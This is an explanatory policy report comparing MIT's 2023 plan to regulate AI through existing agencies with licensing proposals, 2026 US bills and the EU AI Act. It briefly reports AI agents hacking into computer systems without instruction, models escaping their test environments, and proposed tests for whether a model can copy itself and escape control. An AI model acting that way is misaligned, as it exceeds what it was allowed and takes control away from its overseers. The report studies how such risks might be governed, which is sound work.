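# MIT's 2023 plan to regulate AI through existing agencies, compared with licensing and new-agency proposals

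## How MIT's framework would use existing regulators

The United States has no single regulator for artificial intelligence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) polices discrimination in hiring, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the securities markets. Congress created all three long before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about a year, politicians, companies and academics had proposed rival plans for governing systems like ChatGPT.

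On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license powerful models. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) compared this approach to the early, hands-off days of social media. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework on 8 September. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) circulated a draft of its plan on 26 September. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the MIT group circulated a revised version of its plan on 28 November. In December, European Union negotiators agreed the terms of the AI Act.

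These plans can be compared by what triggers oversight, who exercises it, when it starts, and what power it carries. The trigger could be a system's use, its abilities, or the computing power that went into it. Oversight could start before or after release, and its power could range from requesting information to refusing permission. The MIT group started with who should exercise oversight, and its answer was the country's existing regulators.

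### From a stated purpose to a regulator

*A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023) was written by Dan Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's college of computing; Asu Ozdaglar, its deputy dean; and David Goldston, who ran MIT's Washington office, with advice from a committee of thirteen scholars. It begins with a rule of equivalence. If the law regulates an activity when people do it unaided, it should regulate the same activity when they use AI. They defend the rule on mostly practical grounds. Medicine, law, hiring and finance already have rules because mistakes there do serious damage, so those rules would cover many of the riskier uses of AI from the start. Equivalence would also stop firms from escaping a rule by handing the regulated task to software. They contrast this with what they call the EU's "de novo" approach, and they want equivalence to apply to government too, in policing, bail decisions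 and public hiring.

Providers would have to state what an AI system is for before deploying it, and that intended purpose would determine which agency regulates it. A tool for reading scans would go to the FDA, and a tool for ranking job applicants would go to the EEOC. The plan leaves open how detailed the statement must be. Agencies could write rules about it, or courts could settle it case by case, which would give providers and their customers room to work out what disclosures they need. Huttenlocher and colleagues say the court route requires that buyers be able to make real demands of AI companies and enforce the contracts they get. A small clinic buying from a large software firm may be unable to do either.

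The MIT plan would hold AI to the standard a human would have to meet, enforced by the same body that enforces it against humans. As MIT's announcement of the brief points out, impersonating a doctor is already illegal, so an AI system that prescribes medicine while posing as a doctor breaks the same law. The same principle already applies in finance without any new statute. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers, reminded firms in its 2026 oversight report that its rules still apply when they use generative AI. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* passed this reminder on to the law firm's clients. The MIT group would allow stricter rules than humans face where AI can do what people cannot, such as mass surveillance or convincing fake video at almost no cost. It also wants both visible labels and machine-readable marks on AI-made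 images.

Audits then check whether the system does what its provider promised. An audit before release can stop a bad system early, but it may mislead because the test cases may not match real use. For example, the candidates in a test of hiring software may be quite different from the people who later apply. An audit after release uses real cases but requires access to confidential records. Both kinds are easy to rig, so the brief calls for public auditing standards. These could perhaps be set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or by a nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies. Government could require audits in high-risk fields. In other fields, courts could encourage them by treating a provider more severely if its system fails and was never audited.

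Liability, the duty to pay for harm, covers much of what remains, but it is harder to assign when a product runs on another company's model, as a hiring tool might run on a general-purpose model such as GPT-4. The brief calls this arrangement an "AI stack". Primary responsibility falls on whoever provides and uses the finished product. The maker of a component shares responsibility when the component "does not perform as promised", so its liability depends largely on what it promised. Huttenlocher and colleagues advise firms that build on a general-purpose model to ask how it would handle their particular task and to get an enforceable guarantee. A model developer with a strong market position can presumably refuse to give one, which leaves the smaller firm with most of the risk. Ozdaglar argued in MIT's announcement that foundation models, the bottom layer of the stack, "should not be completely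 left out of consideration".

The brief uses a "fork in the toaster" analogy to divide responsibility between provider and user. A person who puts a fork in a toaster cannot blame the manufacturer, provided that people generally know what toasters are and what electricity does. Similarly, a user should be responsible for a clearly irresponsible or unintended use of AI, but only if the provider spelled out the proper uses and built reasonable guardrails against the others. In most cases, the provider is responsible unless it can show both that the user should have known the use was irresponsible and that the provider could neither have foreseen nor prevented it. Suppose a landlord screens tenants with a program sold for writing advertisements. The provider might well show that the landlord should have known better, but it will struggle to show that it could not have foreseen the misuse once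 newspapers have reported other landlords doing the same. This rule is more demanding for AI companies than the brief's reputation as the moderate option suggests.

All of this assumes a provider that can say what its product is for. The maker of a general-purpose system cannot list every use, and Huttenlocher and colleagues give such systems separate rules, nearly all of them phrased as things government "could" or "might" do:

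- Government could make providers disclose whether they intend certain uses, such as medical advice, and require guardrails against unintended ones, which regulation could name.
- Legislatures or courts could impose heavier liability for a harmful use that the provider could reasonably have foreseen and neither blocked nor adequately warned about. Pages of small print would not count as a warning.
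- Providers might have to monitor use after release, much as drug companies often have to track the effects of their products, with government specifying which problems they must find, report and fix.
- Government could require a pilot before a new system becomes widely available.

A general-purpose system would also remain subject to the ordinary law of any field people use it in, whatever its maker declares. The pilot, described in a single sentence, is the framework's closest equivalent to prior approval of the model itself.

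MIT's framework would regulate AI according to its use, through whichever agency already oversees that use. Agencies would rely on their existing powers and practices, so the timing and strictness of oversight would vary by field. The FDA can keep many medical devices off the market until it has reviewed them. The EEOC cannot do this with hiring software and acts largely on complaints.

### The agency in section V

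Many summaries of the brief cover only this much. *MIT experts recommend policies for safe, effective use of AI*, Brown's summary for MIT's own business school, covers the existing-law principle and the stated purpose but omits section V, "An AI Regulatory Agency".

Huttenlocher and colleagues accept that the federal government may need to create a new regulator. They would give it only matters that fall outside already regulated fields and that a system of audits like the one in finance cannot handle. They say its scope should be "as narrow as possible", because people use AI so widely and an agency with a broad remit would be hard to build. Its technical staff could also advise the older agencies. An existing body could take on the job instead if it already has a regulatory mission, enough prestige to recruit good people, and no lingering political disputes from its other work. Either way,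 the FDA would continue to regulate medical AI.

Much of the detailed work might go to a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that, like FINRA, writes and enforces rules under government oversight. Huttenlocher defended the idea in MIT's announcement, arguing that AI needs a responsive regulator. He said government would not be "handing over the keys to the store", because it would charter and oversee the SRO.

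Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted a new body, but they made it the first step and put it in charge of the most powerful models. The MIT group would turn to a new body last, to handle whatever existing regulators don't cover. These differences are about order and scope, and a reader could hold both positions largely without contradiction. The proposals also differ in power, since section V includes no authority to refuse a model's release. How much the order matters depends on how much existing regulators leave uncovered.

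### Where existing regulators run short

The brief concedes that agencies may have to "develop some AI expertise", which now looks optimistic. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a strong AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not write statutes that let civil servants earn that much. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of them former federal AI officials, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that their expertise has been concentrating in private companies. The shortage affects some parts of MIT's plan more than others. To judge a diagnostic tool, the FDA mainly has to know whether the diagnoses are right, and it has long experience of that. Few agencies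 have the different skills needed to judge the general-purpose model underneath.

Laws that require intent are a harder problem, which Huttenlocher and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis. Many statutes apply only to someone who meant to do the act or knew what they were doing. The main federal computer-crime law, for instance, covers a person who "intentionally" gets into a computer without authorization. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, lists several alarming episodes, including one in 2026 in which AI agents hacked into computer systems without instruction. A human who did this would be guilty, but the law recognises no intent in the model, and its developer may never have wanted the break-in, so the equivalence rule cannot be applied. The toaster test helps a little, because it looks at what a provider could have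 foreseen instead of what it intended. But that test decides who is liable for harm, and it cannot establish the intent or knowledge that such crimes require.

Existing agencies also leave some harms uncovered. MIT's framework bases regulation on the purpose stated before deployment, so a model still in testing, with no customers or stated purpose, has no regulator. Yet Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, points to models that escaped their test environments while only the companies that built them were using them. Liability fills this gap poorly. Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that causes a catastrophe will be unable to pay for it, so the prospect of paying deters it too little.

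There was no AI regulator when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. By Thomas's account, both restrictions ended in informal negotiations. The Commerce Department used an existing power, but the episode was nothing like the orderly process the brief describes, in which an AI system's purpose determines which agency regulates it.

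The last difficulty arose after the MIT group had finished, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, courts had for forty years generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article from George Washington University, describes two more constraints from recent rulings. Companies can challenge a rule when it newly harms them, and they have stronger procedural protections when an agency brings an enforcement case.

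These rulings create more difficulty for MIT's approach than for its rivals, because it asks agencies to regulate AI under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Those statutes will often be adequate. A ban on discriminatory hiring, for example, applies whether a manager or a program ranks the candidates. But an agency that wants to regulate the developer of the underlying general-purpose model may have to stretch its statute, and a judge will now decide independently whether the statute goes that far. A new law, if Congress could pass one, could grant that power explicitly.

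### The 2026 argument over a FINRA for AI

The idea of an SRO, which the brief suggests in one sentence, has since received more attention than anything else in it. Thomas made a full proposal in April 2026, apparently without drawing on MIT's. Google published a similar plan in June, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, followed with an essay on 14 July. Within days, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this type. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the administration's plan.

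Every US brokerage firm must join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. It can fine firms or bar them permanently, subject to appeal to the SEC and then to federal court. It can put minor rule changes into effect immediately, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas wants a similar organization for AI because competition pushes each company to cut safety testing, and a rule that binds all of them keeps careful companies from losing out to competitors.

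Google's plan would give a self-regulatory organization (SRO) a much larger role than the MIT group had in mind. MIT's SRO would develop standards and oversee their implementation only in a narrow residual area. Under Google's plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, companies would submit frontier models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Once testing became mandatory, the SRO would work much like a licensing body with industry seats on its board.

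Frazier's objection is based on the model's history. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The Maloney Act extended the arrangement to brokers outside the exchanges and led to FINRA's predecessor. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much wider power to review and rewrite the industry's rules. Courts have since pushed toward more SEC oversight as well. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

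Frazier argues that the Constitution bars Congress from giving coercive power to a private body without supervising it. An AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) could therefore be challenged in court if it were loosely supervised, but tight supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that the SRO was supposed to avoid.

Thomas's second article, published two weeks before Frazier's, anticipates his argument and gives the best reply to it. It begins by giving up the idea of light supervision. The government supervisor would approve every rule, could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write its own if the industry's response was inadequate. It would also keep most of the power to impose major sanctions, such as suspending a model already in use. Thomas still sees value in an SRO's market salaries, funding that does not depend on Congress, and rules drafted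 by people who know the technology. Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency all of these, but it never has, while it has repeatedly combined them in SROs.

Thomas also argues that a private body would be more independent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board of a private body. Presidential control is a current concern, since staff at the Commerce Department's AI center were reporting informally to a White House office by November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

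The evidence seems to favor Thomas in this exchange on only one point, that federal control of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) can grow a great deal without making it useless. FINRA still supervises brokers day to day. Industry capture is a more serious concern than either writer's constitutional argument, since an AI SRO might have a dozen members, while FINRA has thousands. The Council on Foreign Relations writers cite the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Thomas would respond with a majority of independent board members and a levy on computing providers, so that no AI developer controls the SRO's funding. Steele would accept an SRO only as one part of regulation.

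Frazier's own alternative resembles MIT's framework. He would charter several small private evaluators and attach each to the agency with expertise in its field: cybersecurity to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would set common thresholds and a minimum level of testing. This addresses the expertise problem better than the 2023 brief did, but it does less about harms that no existing agency covers. Frazier lists loss of control over a model among the real risks, for example, but names no department to handle it.

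No SRO exists yet. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create one, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The MIT group had also asked for audits,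 but wanted them backed by public standards, with courts or regulators acting on the findings.

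## How licensing by a new agency would work

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. Developers would need the government's permission, which it could refuse or withdraw. Altman was more tentative about this in writing than in speech.

### Altman's written and spoken proposals

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration only requires a company to tell the government that a model exists and supply some facts about it, while licensing requires the company to wait for approval. Altman also asked for internal and external testing before release, publication of the results, and safety standards that a broad group of experts would keep up to date.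 He did not ask for a new US agency in the written testimony.

By the time he spoke, registration had dropped out. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.
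- Safety standards would focus on dangerous abilities. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control.
- Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model meets the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied.

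Senator Lindsey Graham compared the plan to nuclear power. Nobody can build a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Graham thought an AI company would behave better if an agency could put it out of business. Altman agreed, but he narrowed the idea when Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for something so vast. He told her that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, rather than for what models could do in 2023, so by that standard GPT-4 would not have needed a license.

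The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a cabinet-level organization because the risks were numerous, the field moved fast and the government's response needed coordination. He thought it inadequate for each existing agency to apply current law in its own field. Under his proposal, modeled on the FDA, a company would have to make a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, before releasing a system to something like a hundred million people. Outside scientists would review the case, and the agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall.

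Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for an approach close to MIT's four months before MIT circulated its draft. She wrote that a wrench can help to build a desk or an airplane, and that the rules for those products depend on their use. When Graham asked whether Congress should create an agency, she answered "I don't think so", although she allowed that some AI tools might need a license. She worried about delay, since existing regulators had already said they could act in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. Later, Senator Cory Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized AI agency too. She said "Oh, absolutely," but her support was qualified, since her fuller answer was mostly about giving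 the government enough skills and resources.

Josh Hawley, the most skeptical senator, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate, and he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law has gaps. Four months later, Hawley backed a plan that would both create an agency and let people sue.

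### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The one-page framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in September 2023 would require licenses for developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and of models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The first category depends on what a model can do and the second on how people use it, so a small firm that sells face-matching software to the police would need a license even if its model can do nothing else. Blumenthal and Hawley also set a lower threshold than Altman had, since he would not have required a license for GPT-4.

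A developer would first register with an independent oversight body and provide information about its models. To hold a license, the developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit any company seeking a license. It would publish information about models and serious incidents in a database open to consumers and researchers, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff would address at least part of Hawley's worry about regulatory capture.

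All four conditions concern how a company runs itself, whereas Altman had wanted tests that a model must pass. Read literally, the framework would let a developer with an excellent testing program qualify even if the tests produced alarming results.

A license would not protect its holder from lawsuits. The oversight body could act against companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize, and victims could sue through private rights of action, without waiting for a regulator. Congress would also clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. That provision of a 1996 law protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. OpenAI had little to lose from this change, because Altman had already told Graham that the company was not claiming Section 230's protection. The senators relied more on liability than Altman had,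 which put them closer to the MIT group.

Other parts of the page would apply whether or not a developer needs a license. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and to get human review when a company uses it to make an important decision about them. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy and limitations, and mark deepfakes. Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.

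Blumenthal and Hawley left out much of what a licensing law needs. They did not define "sophisticated" or list the high-risk uses. They did not say whether a developer needs a license before training a model or only before releasing it, or on what grounds the oversight body could refuse or revoke one. They also used both "register" and "license" without explaining the difference. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, responded that the government would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted companies to address. Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* is more favorable, but it also calls for specific criteria in the eventual bill, which the oversight body could adjust as it learned more. The missing grounds for refusal are a serious omission even in a one-page outline, because a license that the oversight body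 could not refuse would be little more than registration.

### Objections to licensing

Licenses tend to favor the companies that already have them. Marcus warned the senators that rules could impose costs only large companies can bear, while achieving little else. Altman shared the concern and said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, leaving room for startups and independent researchers. But this helps startups only while they stay small, because one that becomes a serious competitor will cross the threshold just when established companies have most to gain from a slow or unfriendly regulator. The better reply is that the cost of a license may add little to the barrier, because training a frontier model is already so expensive that only a few companies can do it, as Altman told Booker in another context.

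The threshold for requiring a license is hard to set. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law should define what it covers. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power used to train a model, though the line would have to move as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to list dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Officials can estimate computing power before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Abilities are a more direct measure, but officials can't test them until the model exists, which is too late to decide whether a developer needs permission to start training. A workable law would probably use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens to them.

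Open models would be harder to control through licensing, because anyone can download them and the government could not retrieve the copies after withdrawing a license. Altman wanted to exempt less capable open models from licensing but admitted that a smaller model can still do great harm. Marcus was frightened by AutoGPT, open-source software that could write code and use the internet. Outsiders built it a few weeks after OpenAI released plug-ins for ChatGPT, and a license for the underlying model would not necessarily have covered it.

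Licensing can still work for an open model before its first release, while the developer has the only copy, which is a reason to check such models early. But licensing does not help with developers abroad, as Senator Dick Durbin pointed out. Altman answered that the United States could use its influence over the chip supply to persuade other countries to accept common standards. That may be true, but it would take much more than a domestic licensing law.

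A new agency could also be hard to staff. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and "you guys will run circles around 'em" unless it gave them money and scientific expertise. A licensing agency would have few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government testing at this scale could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But those labs employ many of the people the agency would need to hire.

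Staffing looks like the most damaging of these objections. An ordinary inspectorate with too few experts misses problems, but a licensing agency with too few must either delay releases or approve models it has not properly examined. Companies and politicians would press it hard to approve them.

### Licensing after 2023

Altman had changed his message by 8 May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. The federal government had also grown more wary of regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's earlier advocacy of licensing with a federal government that worried about overregulation and actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

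By June 2026, OpenAI had partly returned to its earlier position. Its blueprint for federal rules included private assessors, liability for severe harms, and a check on frontier models that depended on the Commerce Department's CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology found two weaknesses in the plan. The check would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, and OpenAI had stated the liability rule as a single principle, with no standard that a court could apply.

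In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which is narrower than their 2023 framework. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and leaves out the small high-risk systems that the framework would have licensed. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, explains that developers would have to submit the covered models before deployment to be tested for the risks of use as a weapon and loss of human control. The Department of Energy would collect evidence from the testing program to guide later regulation.

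Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a fine of $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part in testing. This duty is weaker than the approval requirement the headline suggests, because a developer could presumably do badly on the tests and release the model anyway, unless officials had some separate power to stop it. The bill does settle a question that the framework left open, by giving the job to an existing department.

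A year later, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote, Solender (2026) reported on 15 September in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

The White House began checking AI models despite President Trump's opposition to regulation. The change started in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent the preceding months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In June, Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call.

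Since the Fable 5 episode, companies know what might happen if they refuse to cooperate, so it is hard to take the word "voluntary" at face value. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had described a bill that requires approval before release as in effect formalizing what the administration was already doing. If that is right, the United States now has something like licensing without a licensing law. A statute would normally tell companies what standard they have to meet and let them challenge a refusal in court. Informal pressure does neither, though it came much faster than legislation.

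### The 2026 bills

As of early December 2026, Congress has three major proposals for regulating frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan is sponsoring a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. None of these proposals is law, and neither is S. 2938.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
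|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency halts available almost at once |
| Approval needed before release | Yes | No, and no binding federal safety standards | No general license, but models must meet federal standards |

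Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme. It would make developers wait for approval, whereas under the other two bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, the government would have to act to stop a release. The SAFE AI Act could be stricter in practice because it requires testing before a company uses a model internally as well as before release, so it would cover models used only by their developers.

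The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address the speed of progress. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An injured person would not have to show that anyone meant the harm, which avoids some of the difficulty with intent in MIT's equivalence rule. The main weakness is that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time companies may have released several generations of models.

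The FRONTIER Act has changed more than the others. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which according to Roll Call would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its effect on state laws made it worse than nothing. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, returned in July with a narrower bill. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

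The July version is also the best guide to how such a law might sort developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Representative Trahan's office, 2026) gives the same threshold as S. 2938, 10^26 operations, and counts later modifications as well as the original training. Higher tiers depend on how much a developer and its affiliates spent on AI over the previous three years. Representative Obernolte's office listed the duties, which included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that rejects thousands of qualified job applicants would not meet that definition, so existing agencies would still have to deal with it.

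Trahan's December revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and the other two bills don't override them either. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

None of the three bills creates the independent oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted in 2023. Each puts the regulator inside a cabinet department, where the president can dismiss the secretary who decides whether to block a model. This difference may matter less now that presidents can also remove the heads of independent agencies. The bills also disagree on whether private organizations or government evaluators should test models. Private organizations can recruit testers more easily because they can pay more than the government, but someone has to make sure they aren't lenient with the companies they test. Government evaluators avoid that conflict, but the Commerce Department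 would have to find enough of them.

Other proposals are less developed. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kennedy, who had asked Altman for plain English in 2023, now had his own bill, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Ban Superintelligence Act combines such a ban with a permit scheme.

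Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three main bills. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help, but any bill not passed before the current Congress ends will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

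## How the EU AI Act and Biden's executive order sort AI systems

The European Union already has the kind of comprehensive AI statute that Congress is still debating. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, negotiators agreed on its terms on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took much less time to produce and had much less legal force. The Act and the order both mix the approaches described so far by addressing particular uses of AI and also singling out the most powerful models.

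### Sorting by use

A provider's duties under the Act depend mainly on what its system is for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk, and a provider can check its system against each one, starting with the highest.

The highest level consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, applies this ban both to apps sold for that purpose and to ordinary image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. This is close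 to MIT's toaster rule for foreseeable misuse.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the older bans a year after they took effect. It also described the power to enforce them as scattered among many national bodies.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a surgical robot. It can also count as high-risk if its use appears on a list that includes scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit and examining visa applications. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, use high-quality data, keep logs, document how it works and allow for human oversight. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

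For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The Act therefore requires companies to meet standards before release but seldom to get permission. A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. It must then write down its reasons, show them to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The company that sells a system is thus the first to judge it, as it would be under MIT's proposed statement of purpose.

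Below the high-risk level, the Act mostly requires disclosure. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI in use, including spam filters and AI-enabled video games, in the lowest level, for which the Act adds no rules.

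### The separate rules for general-purpose models

Sorting by use works poorly for a model with thousands of uses. The Commission's proposal predated ChatGPT, and lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models. Ebers (2024) questions whether these rules contradict the Act's risk-based approach. The rules do fit awkwardly, but MIT's plan needed a similar exception.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a working test for which models count. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and if it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must:

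- keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

The second duty gives small firms a legal right to the information they would have to negotiate for under MIT's plan, though they still have to negotiate for any guarantee. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, including the duty to inform downstream companies.

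The EU AI Act applies stricter rules to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn about a model during training, before MIT's plan would have given it a regulator.

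The provider can argue in its notice that the model is less capable than presumed. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. These rules apply to open-source models too.

The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider has to notify the Commission but doesn't need its approval, so this isn't licensing. But the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, require changes and impose fines. The office may not yet be able to carry out much evaluation. The Commission is still planning to expand the EU's capacity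 to test models before release, and expects the new capacity to be ready by 2027.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendments changed the dates of some of the most important ones. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The maximum fines, given as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, come from Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

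| Category | Position in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | All nine bans apply | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk uses on the list | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
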